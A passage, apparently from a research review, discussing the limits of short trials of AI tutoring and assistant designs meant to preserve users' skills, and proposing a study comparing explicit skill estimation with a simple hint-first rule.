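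The trials were short too. The drivers finished within about an hour, the fraction test came straight after practice, and the logic test was part of the same homework assignment as the training. The gains from several of the designs may therefore have faded within weeks. None of the human trials followed experienced people long enough to show whether a design protects a skill they already have.

The trials also don't show whether an explicit skill estimate is worth the effort. Yuh and Jain's tutor has the most explicit learner state, but their study had no comparison group, and the designs with comparison groups mostly used simpler signals. A direct test would offer two groups of users the same hints, explanations and finished answers. The assistant would choose among these for one group by estimating each person's skill, and for the other by following a simple rule, such as offering a hint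 first and the answer on request. If the first group did no better on unaided work several weeks later, the simple rule would be the better choice because it doesn't require a sensitive record of what each user can't do.
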